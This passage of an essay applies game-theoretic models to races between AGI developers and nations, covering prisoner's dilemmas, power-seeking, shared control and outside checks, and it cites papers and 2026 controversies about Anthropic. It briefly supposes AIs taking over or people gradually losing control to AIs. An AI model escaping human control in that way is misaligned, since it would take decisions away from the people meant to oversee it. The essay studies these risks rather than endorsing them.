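More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and here so do more teams and, surprisingly, more information. When skill matters more than cutting corners (µ = 2), two teams with an enmity of 1 take no risks if they know neither team's capability. The chance of disaster rises to 33% if each knows its own capability and 42% if each knows both, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a good reason to hurry.

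These percentages aren't forecasts, because a team in the model can make its AI perfectly safe by giving up one unit of speed, and no real company has that option. But the model shows a problem with the racing test. When nobody knows anyone's capability, two teams that both cut their safety each still win half the time, so they take on all the risk and neither gains an advantage.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a company whether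 or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why executives who warn about AI also spend billions on building it.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of companies. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each company can put more into both safety and speed. Limiting everyone's computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with only two or three companies.

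### When restraint can last

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries could both hold back. In their model, one of the two is sure to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country that holds back while the other accelerates still has a chance *x*, less than a half, of finishing first.

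A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the loss is larger, mutual restraint is stable because neither country does better by breaking it.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.1, so the gain is 3.2. If *c* is 2, each country gets 6 when both hold back and 4 when both accelerate, but a country that accelerates alone gets 7.2. If *c* is 5, a country that accelerates alone gets only 4.2, less than the 6 it gets when both hold back.

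In both cases, though, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because a second reckless country adds nothing to the cost. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one. With *c* at 5, holding back would be better whatever the rival did if the second country's haste added more than 3.2 to the cost.

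Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about a race that has already started. A catastrophe would ruin the loser as well as the winner, so players face that risk whether they launch or wait, and it doesn't affect their decision. Tan finds a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players launch even though they expect a bad result. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan therefore expects smaller disasters along the way to have little effect on the race.

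This conclusion depends on two strong assumptions, that the rival will launch anyway and that second place is worth almost nothing. In the racing test, this means *a* is the same whether or not you race, so any increase in *p* is worth having. But if your haste makes the first launch more dangerous, the added risk counts against racing.

Everyone could also refrain from building superintelligence. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, this mutual restraint is stable if the chance of disaster is high enough. If a disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, building alone is a mistake when the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

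One commenter objected that the benefit of winning might outweigh the harm of a disaster, because the winner could use all the resources of the reachable universe. If winning were 99 times as good as disaster is bad, building would have positive expected value at any risk of disaster below 99%. But this holds only if a pause would be permanent. On the total view, someone who could build a safer AI ten years later would lose almost nothing by waiting.

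### If the rival might race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a country's own interests even if the country is likely to win. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does.

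They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because a race makes several disasters more likely. AIs might take over, a country might start a war to stop its rival from winning, or people might gradually hand so many decisions to AIs that they lose control without any AI disobeying. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals could steal its models or attack its data centres. Like Scott Alexander, they add that an AI improving itself fast enough to create a decisive lead would be harder to control.

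Even with these changes, a country has a reason to race if there is any chance that its rival will, assuming the two decide independently. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back are now equally good for the country, but if the rival races, the country still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the decisions aren't independent, because a country that races frightens its rival into racing too. On their numbers, if the rival has a 30% chance of racing when you hold back, holding back is better only if your racing would raise that chance above 45%. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race, but note that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which could make holding back better even then.

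Their strongest point may be that fear of a race can start one. In 2025, they thought the United States and China were not yet truly racing, partly because governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between the two countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a future race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. In the racing test, a cut in *a* from 0.6 to 0.5 is just about worthwhile if *wb* is 0.25, but far too large if *wb* is 0.4. A government that exaggerated its rival's faults could therefore take a risk that its own values don't justify.

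### When every developer thinks it is the good one

Several leading AI companies were founded on reasoning similar to the racing test. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI later that year. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which describes its strategy as a bet that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. Musk, who had left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023.

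These founders may all have been sincere, but they have given Google at least three new serious competitors. Suppose three companies are equally likely to win, and each has an *a* of 0.3. Then a more careful company with an *a* of 0.5 joins the race, and all four are equally likely to win. The average *a* rises to 0.35. But if the extra competition reduces everyone's *a* by more than about 14%, the new company has made the world less safe.

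The founders also can't all be right about themselves. If four companies are each 90% sure that they are the best of the four, at least three are wrong. Under the racing test, this uncertainty greatly reduces the fall in *a* that a developer can accept. Against a rival with a *wb* of 0.25, a developer that is certain that it is the better one can accept a 19% fall. One that is 70% sure can accept about 8%, and one that is 50% sure can accept none.

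But if the worse developer is malicious, with a *wb* of −0.45, even a developer that is only 51% sure of being the better one should race if its chance of alignment is above zero. Believing that a rival is malicious can therefore justify almost any risk, so that belief should require strong evidence.

This can go wrong even if nobody is selfish. Suppose ten equally good companies each honestly estimate how much better they are than the others. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and each company races only if it thinks it is better by more than one standard deviation. Each has only a 16% chance of racing, but there is an 82% chance that at least one will, which gives the others more reason to race too.

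Money makes it harder to judge honestly how much risk a better developer is worth. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which over 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that people could lose control of it, or that a few people could use it to gain too much power. They also accuse the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and trying to "amass power in the name of the greater good".

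Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, says in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) that a group of people who disagree on almost everything are all worried by any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

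This is a serious objection to trusting Anthropic's opinion of itself, but it doesn't show that it would be better for any other company to win. Some signatories have also founded AI companies. Anthropic can answer that it warns about these dangers because it takes them seriously. It can also point out that it received the highest of the Future of Life Institute's safety grades, though that grade was only a C+. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still not be good enough.

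In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who signed the statement, examines the usual defence from leaders of AI companies, who often say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. The racing test gives this defence some support. Suppose a careful developer has an *a* of 0.6, its careless rival has an *a* of 0.3, and an aligned future is worth 0.35 whoever wins. If racing raises the careful developer's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, its *a* can fall to about 0.47 before racing does more harm than good.

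That calculation assumes that the careless rival doesn't become more careless in response. It also takes the race for granted, which is Soares's main complaint. He isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he is confident that anyone who does has an even greater duty to do everything they can "to *change the circumstances*".

### Whether pessimism justifies seeking power

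Someone with a linear view might go further and decide to trust nobody else with the future. If the best futures are a narrow target, and other people's values will never match yours, almost everything you care about may depend on how much power you have. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this argument near the end of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* and reject it as a guide for most people.

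They first imagine a world in which almost nobody's values converge. You have a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. If you spend your life seeking power and multiply your share by 100, the future will achieve a millionth instead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then imagine a world in which many humans, aliens and AIs would come to share values after careful reflection. As in MacAskill's earlier comparison, the future is worth 10% of the best possible one if humanity survives, so raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also add a millionth of the best possible value. They think someone who devoted their life to it could do better than that. So if you don't know which world you live in, you should mostly act as if others might come to agree with you.

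MacAskill's second reason is more personal. If nobody's values converge, he expects that he would care much less about distant galaxies and that something closer to ordinary morality would seem right to him. He would then have the least use for power in the situation where he could most reasonably seek it.

The first reason is much weaker for someone who already runs a leading AI company. If such a person could raise their chance of controlling an aligned superintelligence from 10% to 20%, they would gain, in expectation, a tenth of everything they valued, 100,000 times as much as a millionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow an exception for people who can multiply their power enormously, but unfortunately these are the people whose decisions about superintelligence matter most.

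But even two developers who each think the other's future would be worthless have a reason to bargain. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, their enmity is 1. With µ at 0.5 and nobody's capability known, the chance of disaster is 75%, so each has only a 12.5% chance of success. If they agreed to take full care and divide the galaxies equally, each would be certain to get half of what it wanted. That is four times as good for each as racing if value is proportional to the number of galaxies, even counting the other's half as worthless.

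### Sharing control

The racing test compares racing only with holding back, but sharing control might be better than either. Suppose both developers join a single project that keeps the original *a* and produces a future worth 0.4. Racing against a rival with a *wb* of 0.25 is then better only if it reduces *a* by less than 7%, rather than 19% without the option to share. Sharing power with a malicious rival would probably be worth less. If that future were worth 0.2, racing would be worthwhile only if it reduced *a* by less than about 44%, whereas without the option to share it would be worthwhile at any chance of alignment above zero.

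Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the United States could promise to share power and benefits and to protect China's sovereignty if China lets it develop superintelligence alone. Inspectors could track computer chips and researchers to check that China kept the agreement. The essay argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. On a linear view, the two are equally good if the danger is the same. But if racing lowers *a* from 0.6 to 0.5, the 80% share is worth 0.48 of the pie (0.6 × 0.8) and the 80% chance only 0.40 (0.5 × 0.8).

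China would have to believe that the United States would keep its promise after winning. A joint project would give China more protection, but according to the essay, one is politically very unlikely at present. However, hostile countries have become partners before, as Egypt and Israel did in the late 1970s after several wars. A coalition without China might be easier to form, and could still promise to share the benefits with everyone.

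A joint project could also become tyrannical. Forethought therefore prefers projects that keep power divided among several companies in a leading country, among a group of democracies, or across the whole world. It would also extend its idea of temporary rules to all major new laws and institutions, which would expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

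### Limits and outside checks

Rivals could also stay separate and agree on limits. For example, once AIs were rapidly improving themselves, each country could agree not to combine its companies' computers. Forethought thinks combining them would quickly triple the computing power available for the biggest training runs. Countries could also agree to require people to approve important decisions. Either side might cheat, but according to the essay, spies would probably soon notice, and the other side could then speed up as well. Abraham and colleagues agree that verification is essential, because a country that suspects its rival of speeding up will want to do the same.

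Companies may be able to slow down without waiting for a treaty. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company convincingly commits to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. A government could have a similar effect by funding its own cautious project. But a promise that a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient won't convince its rivals, so the withdrawn promises to pause are more harmful than they might seem.

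Tan suggests changing what the players stand to gain or lose. The law could make a company pay for the damage its AI did to everyone, and the winner could be required to share its prize with the losers. Tan argues that the threat of damages would discourage unsafe launches even though nobody could collect after extinction, because the same failures could cause either smaller disasters or extinction. Sharing the prize reduces the reason to hurry. In the two-team example where nobody knows any team's capability, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 75% to 50%, and reducing it to 0.25 eliminates the risk.

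Threats are more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Hendrycks and others for countries to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. This might delay superintelligence. But if companies learned to resist cyberattacks, only missiles would be left, and a country that misjudged what was in a data centre could start a nuclear war.

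Outside checks are useful even if people disagree about who should develop superintelligence first. Forethought recommends testing AIs for secret loyalties, making them refuse to help with coups, and limiting what even a company's senior executives can access. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers so no single company controlled all their AI.

A developer that really is better has little to lose from such checks. They might slow it down enough to lower its chance of winning from 90% to 85%, against a rival with a *wb* of 0.25. The checks would still be worthwhile if they raised *a* from 0.5 to at least 0.512. If the developer's leaders are wrong and the rival is better, the delay itself does good by giving the rival a better chance of winning.
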